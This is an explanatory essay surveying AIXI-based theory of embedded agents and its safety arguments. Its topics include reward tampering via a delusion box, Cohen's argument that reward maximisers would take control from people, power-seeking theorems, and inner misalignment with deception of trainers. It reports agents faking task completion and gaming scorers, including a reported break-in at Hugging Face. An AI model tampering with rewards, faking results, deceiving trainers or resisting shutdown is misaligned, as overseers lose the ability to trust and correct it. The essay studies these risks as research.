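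Wyeth's remedy for the anvil problem helps more with damage than with upgrades. An agent can learn from examples that damage makes its arm disobey. It is much harder for the agent to predict what it would do if it were ten times smarter, because it would already need to be that smart to work out the details. Wyeth suspects that some approximations of AIXI, given more computing power, would classify their earlier mistakes as interference. They might then seek still more computing power to reduce it. He hasn't been able to prove that they would.

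### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Solomonoff induction can do this by treating actions and percepts as one alternating sequence, so that the same program has to explain both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call an agent with these beliefs joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* was the first paper to analyse it in detail.

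Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a robot has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it turns left 90% of the time and its charger is on the left. Under the second, it turns right 90% of the time and the charger is on the right. If it considers turning left, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%, so it expects a 90% chance of finding the charger. It expects the same if it considers turning right. AIXI would put the chance at 50% either way, because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about where the charger is. Joint AIXI follows what philosophers call evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it, whereas causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects.

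Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and gets that number back as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the predictor never comes to reliably assign high probability to the next reward matching the action. AIXI's own mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are, because it includes a short program that takes the action as input and outputs it as the reward.

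The failure disappears if the probabilities of the possible next symbols are rescaled to add up to 1. With this correction, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in which the interaction never ends, even if an adversary picks the actions. Together, the two results imply that the uncorrected predictor fails because it repeatedly reserves some probability for there being no next percept, not because it predicts the wrong reward. On the death interpretation, this means it repeatedly assigns some probability to its own death.

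However, Wyeth and Hutter did not prove that joint AIXI itself fails, as researchers had assumed it does. No program can produce the troublesome sequence of actions, and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, might never produce it either. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. They also doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but this remains an open problem.

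### Reasoning about equals

AIXI has similar trouble with other agents like itself. A Bayesian learner will eventually predict accurately if the truth is among its hypotheses, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. When two AIXIs interact, this condition fails because neither is among the other's hypotheses. Adding the second agent to the first one's hypotheses changes how the first behaves, so the second needs a new hypothesis about the first. That changes the second agent, and so on without end.

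In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano resolved this circularity with the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies, so neither "yes" nor "no" would be right. To handle such cases, a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed.

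Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to define a reflective version of AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle, and the agent can run on a machine with the same access, so a hypothesis can contain the agent or another equally powerful one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein extended the theory in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) and found that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program can approximate them by revising its answers over time. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because this computability result is better than any that exists for exact AIXI.

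The theory requires agents to share an oracle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), agents whose hypotheses contain a grain of truth eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own strategy. But different reflective oracles can give different answers, and some aren't limit computable. The paper concedes that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. It speculates that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind, but it seems strange for machines from competing companies.

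### Universes that contain the agent

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which describes the agent's own behaviour together with everything else. This goes further than giving AIXI a better model of other agents. What the agent learns about itself can be evidence about its environment, and vice versa. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

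A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can reuse most of the first agent's description for the second. An agent that favors simpler descriptions therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it somewhat, and experience can strengthen or weaken this expectation. In practice, the resemblance might come from a shared origin, as when two AI systems are copies of the same base model.

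This changes how the agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that considers only the effects of its action will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. An agent that believes the copy will match its choice with probability q expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. It can learn from experience how similar they are, without reading the copy's code.

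Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way, so not everyone would call this an improvement. The agent does differ substantially from AIXI, which reasons causally and would defect.

The agents also need beliefs that can include each other, which is the grain-of-truth problem again. The paper proposes a "Reflective Universal Inductor", a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. The paper proves that one exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles. But nobody can run it exactly, because no computable predictor can learn every computable universe.

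### New theory or small patches?

Demski and Garrabrant think that embedded agents need a theory that doesn't exist yet, partly because knowing yourself can make it harder to choose. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and can read its own program. The program searches for a proof of what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If the agent proved the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. The agent can work this out by reading its program. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement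 itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds a proof of the statement and takes the $5.

A related problem is that an agent that assigns probabilities has to divide by zero to evaluate an action it is certain not to take. Joint AIXI avoids this because its mixture gives every possible action some probability. But an agent can still be wrong about actions it never takes, and the main convergence theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* guarantees only that agents eventually do nearly the best they can according to their own beliefs.

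Some researchers start from the world instead of the agent. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring define intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent. Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

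Wyeth expects that some embarrassingly small change to AIXI will solve the problems, or at least patch them well enough for superintelligence. He points out that evolution seems to have patched them in humans, though not very thoroughly, and that people who believed in souls still discovered neuroscience. He adds that the standard way of training language models doesn't address embeddedness at all, yet many people expect agents based on these models to become AGI soon.

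Language models are good evidence that developers can build capable systems without first working out the theory, but weaker evidence that AIXI needs only a small fix. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes, language-model agents predict actions and percepts jointly, so in this way they resemble joint AIXI more than AIXI. They may have avoided some of AIXI's problems because their developers never built in the boundary between agent and environment that causes them.

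Demski and Garrabrant also want to understand agents like Emmy as well as they understand Alexei, including how she could trust a more intelligent successor, and a capable system doesn't provide that understanding. The repairs to AIXI help with self-reference, but they assume unlimited computation, so they don't explain how an agent should reason when it is too small to hold even one accurate model of its world. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI, since it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Wyeth wants to delay self-improving AI, so he would like someone to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves and to find the smallest change that would let them.

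## Do the dangers derived for AIXI carry over to systems built differently?

People who disagree about AIXI's value as a theory mostly agree that it would be dangerous. They expect it to take control of its own rewards and to stop anyone from interfering. A machine could satisfy the premises behind these predictions without otherwise resembling AIXI. Some of the premises are weak enough to fit many kinds of agent, but others fit AIXI much better than they fit a language model.

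### The delusion box

Reward tampering means gaining reward by taking control of the process that produces it. Ring and Orseau studied it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by giving AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box runs to convert what the world sends into what the agent receives. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Nobody tells the agent about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

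An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, in every cycle. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that it has a delusion box, and expects an average reward of r if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if every world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

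$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest behaviour earns 0.5 per cycle, the agent has to be 67% sure of the box. If honest behaviour earns 0.9, it has to be 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

Agents that don't maximise reward can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is to observe a certain result. It will use the box to show itself that result whenever this is quicker than bringing the result about. An agent that wants to predict its inputs will use the box to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from data it has made up. The goal-seeking and predicting agents have to blind themselves to the world to cheat, but the reward maximiser can falsify the reward alone and still see everything else, so it remains as capable as before.

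In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard remarks that these arguments are not specific to AIXI and that, although Ring and Orseau write them formally, they are not complete proofs. The reward argument works with any prior that gives the box enough weight, but it needs an agent that plans ahead and values the reward signal itself. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, says that tampering is almost by definition the most rational choice for such an agent.

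Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, where the environment can read and change it. A reward maximiser with a delusion box can get a reward of 1 in every cycle, so only a change to its code can leave it worse off. In their example, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to 0. The best reward maximiser therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. AIXI's strict boundary between agent and environment excludes this case, so the anvil problem doesn't show that real reward maximisers would be careless about their own survival.

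### From tampering to takeover

In the 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a machine with a falsified reward would not leave people alone, even though a delusion box itself harms nobody. People can switch off a machine or repair its reward channel, so an agent that maximizes reward over a long time has to stop them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

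An agent that repairs software might receive its reward from a test program. If the program's log has always been right, everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward comes from working software and the hypothesis that it comes from whatever the program writes in its log. The agent can find out which is true by altering the log once. If the reward follows the log, the agent can get more reward by controlling the log than by repairing software.

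Cohen lists the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They concern an agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an environment it has to learn about. Some of them fit better than others for a language-model agent trained in episodes that each have one task and one score.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its environment. This seems plausible for today's best agents, which have read a great deal about how developers train and grade such systems.
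2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding. This is doubtful, since nobody has built a planner into these agents and much of their behaviour imitates people.
3. It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical process that delivers it. This probably holds for any agent that knows about the real world.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply. This often fails in a short episode.
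5. If nobody can give a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Whether this applies depends on the agent's tools and on how well its developers have contained it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible. Cohen applies this to systems well beyond human level, and doesn't expect merely human-level AI to be an existential danger except by helping to create something more advanced.

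Cohen's own example of an exception to the third assumption is a program that has only ever seen chessboards. For this program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than one involving a computer, a simulated game and a memory cell. He thinks such exceptions will become rarer, because economically useful agents mostly have to deal with the real world and will often start from a pretrained model of it.

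A commenter on *Announcing AIXI Labs* raises a different doubt about the third assumption. People know that they perceive the world through their eyes and ears, yet they still learn what other people want. So an agent might understand exactly how its reward reaches it and still treat the reward as information about its task. The six assumptions rule this out only if the agent's goal is to receive reward.

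How cheap the test is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per task, and altering the log earns 1 if reward follows the log and 0 if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that reward follows the log. With n tasks left, it can alter the log once and afterwards do whichever earned more. This beats honest work if

$$0.01\times 0.2\,n>0.99\times 0.8$$

which is true when n is at least 397. If only one task is left, the agent needs to be more than 80% sure before it alters the log. Cohen accepts that a short horizon casts serious doubt on the fourth assumption, but he expects that many people will want agents that plan for the long term.

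Training in episodes adds another kind of experiment, which requires no planning. If one attempt in ten thousand happens to alter the log and gets a high score, the training algorithm makes that behaviour more likely. After enough training, the agent may alter logs routinely, even though it never weighed the consequences in any single attempt. But the algorithm can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred and gone unpunished. Reinforcement is therefore a good explanation of why an agent would fake test results, but it doesn't explain well why one would take over a country's power supply, because that would require the agent to generalise a long way from its training.

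Developers might also try to avoid tampering by changing what the agent maximises. Tom Everitt and others proposed in 2021 that an agent should judge every plan by its present reward function. The agent would then gain nothing by rewriting the function, because high scores from the new version would not count under the present one. Cohen objects in his essay that the agent could still feed the function false inputs, as with the delusion box. He considers the proposed remedy for this unworkable in general, because the agent would already have to know its environment, and nobody can write a perfect model of the world by hand.

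Cohen's own design, BoMAI, is meant to break the fifth assumption. Its developers would seal the human operator in with the agent until the episode ended, and any threat to the seal would end the episode at once. Events outside could not then affect the rewards the agent tries to maximize. Cohen thinks this could work but doubts that many developers would go to the trouble.

He also estimated the probabilities involved, deliberately erring towards optimism. If at least ten groups run dangerously advanced agents without trying to avoid the six assumptions, he gives a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one of them anyway. After adding the chances that laws or other interventions prevent such agents, he puts the probability of survival at 61% at most. These are one researcher's judgements, and he gives little weight to the possibility that trained systems don't pursue reward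 at all.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Alex Turner made the best-known case that a system trained with reward may not want reward in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues, as in shard theory, that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. The resulting system needn't care about reward, just as an animal bred for speed needn't care about breeding. If it has never tampered with a log, training has never strengthened any tendency to do so. It may even know that tampering would bring more reward and still not want to do it. A comment on *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* compares this to a mathematician who would probably refuse a drug that would make her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

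Cohen replies that an agent can't be good at getting reward in general unless it tries to. His example is an agent that developers repeatedly place in unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the first few attempts to find out what earns reward and the rest to get as much as possible. An agent that has learned to do this in games should at least consider the same strategy elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. Cohen thinks we can learn little about a pure reinforcement learner from people who don't chase pleasure at all costs, because people have many innate desires that no reward taught them.

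Turner's defenders answered that their theory already included the genome's contribution, as built-in reward circuits. They also pointed out that a keen video game player wants a high score, but not by cheating. This seems a strong reply. Cohen's example shows that a capable agent must be able to work out what is rewarded and use that information. It doesn't show that the agent will keep using it when it could get reward by tampering instead of doing the task. Cohen thinks the agent's deeper motive makes no difference, since an agent that deliberately pursues reward for any reason will do the same things. But once the agent can cheat, whether it does depends on that motive.

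An agent may have reason to tamper even if it has no interest in reward, though. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its rewards, if only to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems and knows that training might change this goal has a reason to interfere with training. Instead of assuming that the agent wants reward, this argument assumes that it understands what training does to it and has some lasting goal.

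Wyeth makes a further argument in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. He expects developers to run models on tasks that last for weeks and to keep updating them with rewards as they work. Developers might also write the rewards into the text the model reads, to help steer it. The model would then be in a situation much like AIXI's. By then, training would have rewarded it almost solely for pursuing reward, across a huge range of tasks and several changes of setting. Neural networks are worrying only because they generalise well, and Wyeth suggests that one that generalises well enough should generalise towards something like AIXI.

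He names three ways in which this could fail.

- The rewards might stop or change their form when training ends, and whatever the system had learned to pursue might no longer make sense.
- The system might come to see itself differently as it became more intelligent, stop caring about reward, and pretend to care until it had a good opportunity to act.
- It might have preferred a stand-in for reward from the beginning, and nobody would notice until some change, such as a new year or a strange prompt, separated the two.

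Discussions with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the second and especially the third. He asks why a new year would upset a system's goals but not its abilities. One answer is that a system's factual mistakes get corrected much more reliably than its goals do. A system that misunderstood how software works would soon write software that failed, but an unusual goal may cause no failure that anyone would notice, because a system can have such a goal and still understand software perfectly.

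Which goal training selects also depends on whether the possible goals earn different scores. Suppose "make the software work" and "make the log report success" would earn the same score in 999 of 1,000 episodes, but in the remaining one the log is easy to alter. If the system alters the log and developers don't notice, the second goal earns more in that episode. If they notice and lower the score, the first goal earns more than the second, but so does "make the log report success unless someone is checking". Generalisation across many tasks favours a simple goal that fits all the scores. Pursuing reward is one such goal, and following instructions is another if the scores are usually accurate.

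### What agents have done when they could cheat

Recent agents sometimes act as Cohen would predict. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to complete it. Faking completion is a form of tampering, since it improves the record without improving the result.

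In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' abilities. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, investigator Ryan Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents most often joined in to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

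This is evidence that trained systems can pay attention to how people score them, but it doesn't establish that they value reward as AIXI does. An agent may want a high score because its instructions tell it to pass the test, or because training has strengthened a habit of looking for whatever a checker will accept. Greenblatt also reports that agents recruited other agents to end their own attempts early to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about the reward for its own episode would have no obvious reason to agree. The investigators relied partly on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced the agents.

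Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving an agent a task, credibly telling it that nobody will use the score, and seeing whether it still tries to improve the score. An agent with a goal about reward should stop trying if it believes no reward depends on the score, whereas an agent acting from habit might continue. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones. Investigators would ask what motivated the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

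### Power as a means to most ends

An agent that doesn't care about its reward might also seek control over people. Everitt and colleagues say that improving itself, surviving, keeping its goals and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal. They note exceptions where other agents are involved. For example, an agent might do better by changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

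*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alex Turner and several co-authors, formalized part of this idea. In a simple example, an agent must open one of two doors. The first door leads to three outcomes, from which the agent can choose freely, and the second leads to only one. If the four outcomes have random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best plan uses the first door three times in four.

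If the second door means being switched off and the first means carrying on, most ways of assigning the values favour carrying on, even though none of them includes survival as a goal. Turner and his co-authors measure power, roughly, by how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the three outcomes behind the first door averages 0.75. The single outcome behind the second averages 0.5, so the first door gives the agent more power.

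The theorem covers environments whose state the agent can fully observe, and it requires a symmetry in which the options that one choice leaves open include a copy of those that the other leaves open. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes. The proof doesn't use a simplicity prior, but it assumes that the agent acts optimally, which no trained system does in a complicated world.

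Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They replaced it with retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the example, an agent that always picks the second-best outcome also uses the first door three times in four, as does one that always picks the worst. If someone swaps the values of two outcomes, these agents swap their choices too, and there are more outcomes behind the first door. An agent that opens the second door whatever the values are isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

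The later theorem needs none of AIXI's five features. Language model training also seems loosely retargetable, since developers can use the same methods to produce very different behaviour. But a count of possible goals gives a probability only if someone specifies how likely each goal is. Developers don't pick goals at random and can try to choose ones that favour the second door. The count also changes if the values of the outcomes are related. If the three outcomes behind the first door are slight variations on one result, with nearly equal values, that door leads to the best outcome only about half the time.

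In his paper *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned how widely this kind of argument applies. He asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random, and found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He found no such bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources, the other items on Nick Bostrom's list of common means. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

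The example with the doors illustrates his point. Suppose the agent can't choose among the three outcomes behind the first door but gets one of them at random. If values are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average of the three is as likely to be below the fourth value as above it, so the first door has no advantage unless the agent can choose among its outcomes. The bias against chance can also be small. If an agent can have either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, with values drawn in the same way, the toss is the best option 29% of the time, compared with 33% without a bias.

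Gallow's objection is compatible with the theorems, since he too finds a bias towards keeping options open. He disputes the step from "more options" to "more resources" or "control over people". An attempt to seize a power station may fail and leave the agent with fewer options. Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on the agent's actual goal and its chances of success, and we can learn very little about either from a random sample of goals.

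AIXI is defined to maximize its reward over as much of the future as it considers, so even a slightly lower risk of interference is worth something to it. Cohen adds that an off switch might not help, because the agent could first start another program that would keep guarding its reward channel after the agent had stopped. An agent whose goal is to finish one piece of software by Friday has less to gain from such a scheme. METR's June report fits this distinction. Its evaluators had seen agents take egregious actions in the service of a task, but they were not aware of agents taking such actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

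### A goal that nobody chose

A trained system can end up pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on, a problem called inner misalignment. This can't happen to AIXI, because its objective is part of its definition. One commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* says their main objection to using AIXI in alignment research is that it doesn't account for this problem.

Wyeth replies that AIXI has something similar. Its rewards come from the environment, so it has to learn what produces them, and it can learn this wrongly. For example, a delivery robot running on AIXI might consider two hypotheses. Under the first, it receives a reward whenever a customer confirms a delivery. The second is the same until a certain date, after which the reward comes from stacking parcels in a warehouse. The second would normally take a longer program to describe. But with an unlucky choice of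 universal computer, its program might be 5 bits shorter than the first's, which would give it 32 times the weight. Both hypotheses predict every reward before the date, so earlier experience can't reduce this lead. When the date arrives, the robot starts stacking parcels instead of delivering them, and its goal seems to an onlooker to have changed.

Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior might favour such hypotheses even without bad luck. A short program can simulate an entire universe, and the prior doesn't penalise it for taking a long time to run, because only a program's length counts. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe and realise that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they could produce data that matched that person's observations exactly until a crucial moment and then differed.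 Researchers call such a hypothesis malign.

Everitt and colleagues think it is unclear how much this would affect a practical agent, though they liken it to aggressive memes, which do interfere with human reasoning. Wyeth was sceptical at first, partly because different simulators might intervene at different times and in different directions. He now finds the argument plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can stop an agent from learning what it needs to know.

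The analogy between malign hypotheses and inner misalignment fails when new evidence arrives. If the robot gets no reward for its first stack of parcels, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the robot goes back to making deliveries. A trained system that wanted to stack parcels could understand that stacking earns no reward and keep doing it. More data corrects a false belief, but it corrects a goal only if some training process uses the data to change the system. Malign hypotheses are harder to correct when the first mistake is irreversible, or when they keep the agent from trying the action that would refute them.

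Inner misalignment also gives a system a reason to deceive its trainers, one that AIXI lacks. A system that wants to stack parcels, and knows that training could remove this desire, may deliver them perfectly until training ends. AIXI might deceive people to protect its rewards, but it has no need to protect its objective, because nothing in its definition can change that objective.

Wyeth admits that the distinction between goals and beliefs can be fragile, and that he is confused about how much of inner misalignment his analogy captures. Cohen says in the same discussion that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, but he doubts that it will be a problem for highly advanced agents. His doubt depends on the claim that such agents will pursue reward, and he regards agents that do so as dangerous anyway because his argument about tampering applies to them.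 Wyeth also thinks that both reward pursuit and inner misalignment are dangerous by default.

The table lists what each argument requires. Only the malign hypotheses depend on AIXI's prior.

| Danger | AIXI features its argument needs | Would a weaker assumption suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reward | Learned model, planning, and an objective defined on what the agent perceives | For minor cases, yes: training can reinforce tampering that happens to score well |
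| Taking control from people to protect reward | Learned model, long-term planning, and reward as a fixed objective | Partly: another lasting goal could also give a reason to resist interference, but a short horizon weakens it |
| Self-preservation | Learned model, planning and a fixed objective, but without the strict boundary | Often: a lasting goal is enough if the agent must keep running to achieve it |
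| Seeking power in general | None of the five | Retargetability and a suitable spread of goals are enough for a tendency, but not for a catastrophe |
| Inner misalignment | None; AIXI's fixed objective excludes it | Yes: several goals earn the same reward in training |
| Malign hypotheses | Prior over all computable environments, plus planning to act on it | Unclear: a badly biased learned model could cause similar mistakes |

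## What should safety research assume about how future systems are built?

Researchers have to develop safety methods before anyone knows how the most dangerous systems will work, so every method relies on a guess about that. A proof about reward maximisers may be worthless for a system that doesn't maximise reward, and a technique for checking written reasoning can't be used on a system that doesn't write its reasoning down. A method that assumes less is less likely to fail on an unexpected design, but it can usually guarantee less.

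### Agents that expect the worst

One line of work tries to make AIXI cautious. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers only its most probable hypotheses about the world, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed a chosen threshold β. The agent values each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses and follows the plan with the highest value.

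In his forum post of the same title, Cohen imagines such an agent on a computer in Oxford. Its reward might depend on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Suppose the agent assigns 80% probability to the keyboard hypothesis and 20% to the satisfaction hypothesis. Honest work earns 0.8 under both. Seizing the keyboard earns 1 under the keyboard hypothesis and 0.1 under the satisfaction hypothesis. AIXI would seize the keyboard, because it would expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 from doing so. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent has to consider both hypotheses, so it values the seizure at its worst case, 0.1, and keeps working. With β = 0.75, the keyboard hypothesis is enough on its own, and the agent seizes the keyboard.

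Expecting the worst discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that people already trust. The agent hands over control when, under a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, the mentor might earn more reward than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice as much reward as tails, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

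The safety theorem covers events, such as disasters, that have never happened. If a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognise the event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to define the disaster or even think of it in advance. The proof uses a hypothesis that matches the real world exactly until the disaster happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing can refute this hypothesis beforehand, so if β is high enough, the agent always takes it into account and values causing the disaster at zero. Leike and Hutter's "hell" is the same kind of hypothesis, and it stopped AIXI from ever acting under a bad prior. Here the designers want the hypothesis to influence the agent, and the mentor keeps the agent from getting stuck.

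The required pessimism can be extreme. The agent's chance of breaking the rule is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the weight of its disastrous twin as a fraction of w. If w is 1% and the twin takes 10 more bits to describe than the true world, getting the risk down to 1% requires a β of about 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first reduces the pessimism needed, because the agent then starts with more weight on the true world. Cohen admits in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much more capable than people. A commenter adds that it wouldn't take drastic action even in an emergency.

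Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and much to lose. If L is 1,000 and the agent earns 0.8 per step, a scheme that would yield 1 per step isn't worth trying if the risk of getting −1,000 instead is more than about 1 in 5,000. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1. The mentor also takes over at random times to explore, with a probability that falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

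Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent matches or beats its best mentor at almost all steps and show how quickly this happens, which the 2020 paper could not. They also prove that the agent's own optimising never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has.

These guarantees are only as good as the mentors, since the agent avoids only what they avoid. They also require that the agent's hypotheses include the true world, and that engineers can set its beliefs about reward and have it act on them. A penalty on reward wouldn't restrain a trained system that had acquired some goal other than reward. Nobody can run either agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) acknowledge that the programme is a bet that somebody will find tractable approximations of ideal agents like these, but the approximations might lose the guarantees.

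### Staying close to an imitator

One result of this kind has already led to an experiment with a language model. Developers often limit what reinforcement learning can do to a model by penalising departures from a "base policy", which is usually the model as it was before that training. The base policy learned to predict human text, so staying close to it should keep the agent's behaviour fairly human. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

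$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

where π(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a and b(a) is the base policy's. An agent that always does what the base policy does one time in a thousand pays ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats. If the base policy never does it, the price is infinite, so any finite budget rules it out.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection is weaker than it looks, because the base policy only predicts what people would do. Suppose a woman would never press a certain button, but a predictor of her behaviour can't rule this out and gives a 1% chance that she will. The predictor is still good, since her behaviour diverges from its forecast by only 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button incurs a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for departing from the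 predictor, although its divergence from the woman's actual behaviour is infinite.

Their theorem is about an ideal imitator, which applies Solomonoff induction to a record of human actions. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on chooses whatever earns a nearly maximal score. The twin's program is longer by at most

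$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\ \text{bits}$$

Here U is the utility function, E is the event that sets off the switch, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for good actions. The search also needs one number, the target score v multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history h so far. Once E happens, an agent can pursue a nearly maximal score with a total penalty of at most Δ bits, however long it continues.

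If Δ is 30, each twin has about a billionth of the weight of the hypothesis it copies. Sampling actions from the imitator would almost never produce a twin's behaviour. But a reward-seeking agent needs to diverge from the imitator by 30 bits (about 21 nats) only once, and can behave like a twin from then on. The same kind of unrefuted hypothesis that makes the pessimistic agent cautious gives this agent a way to get more reward.

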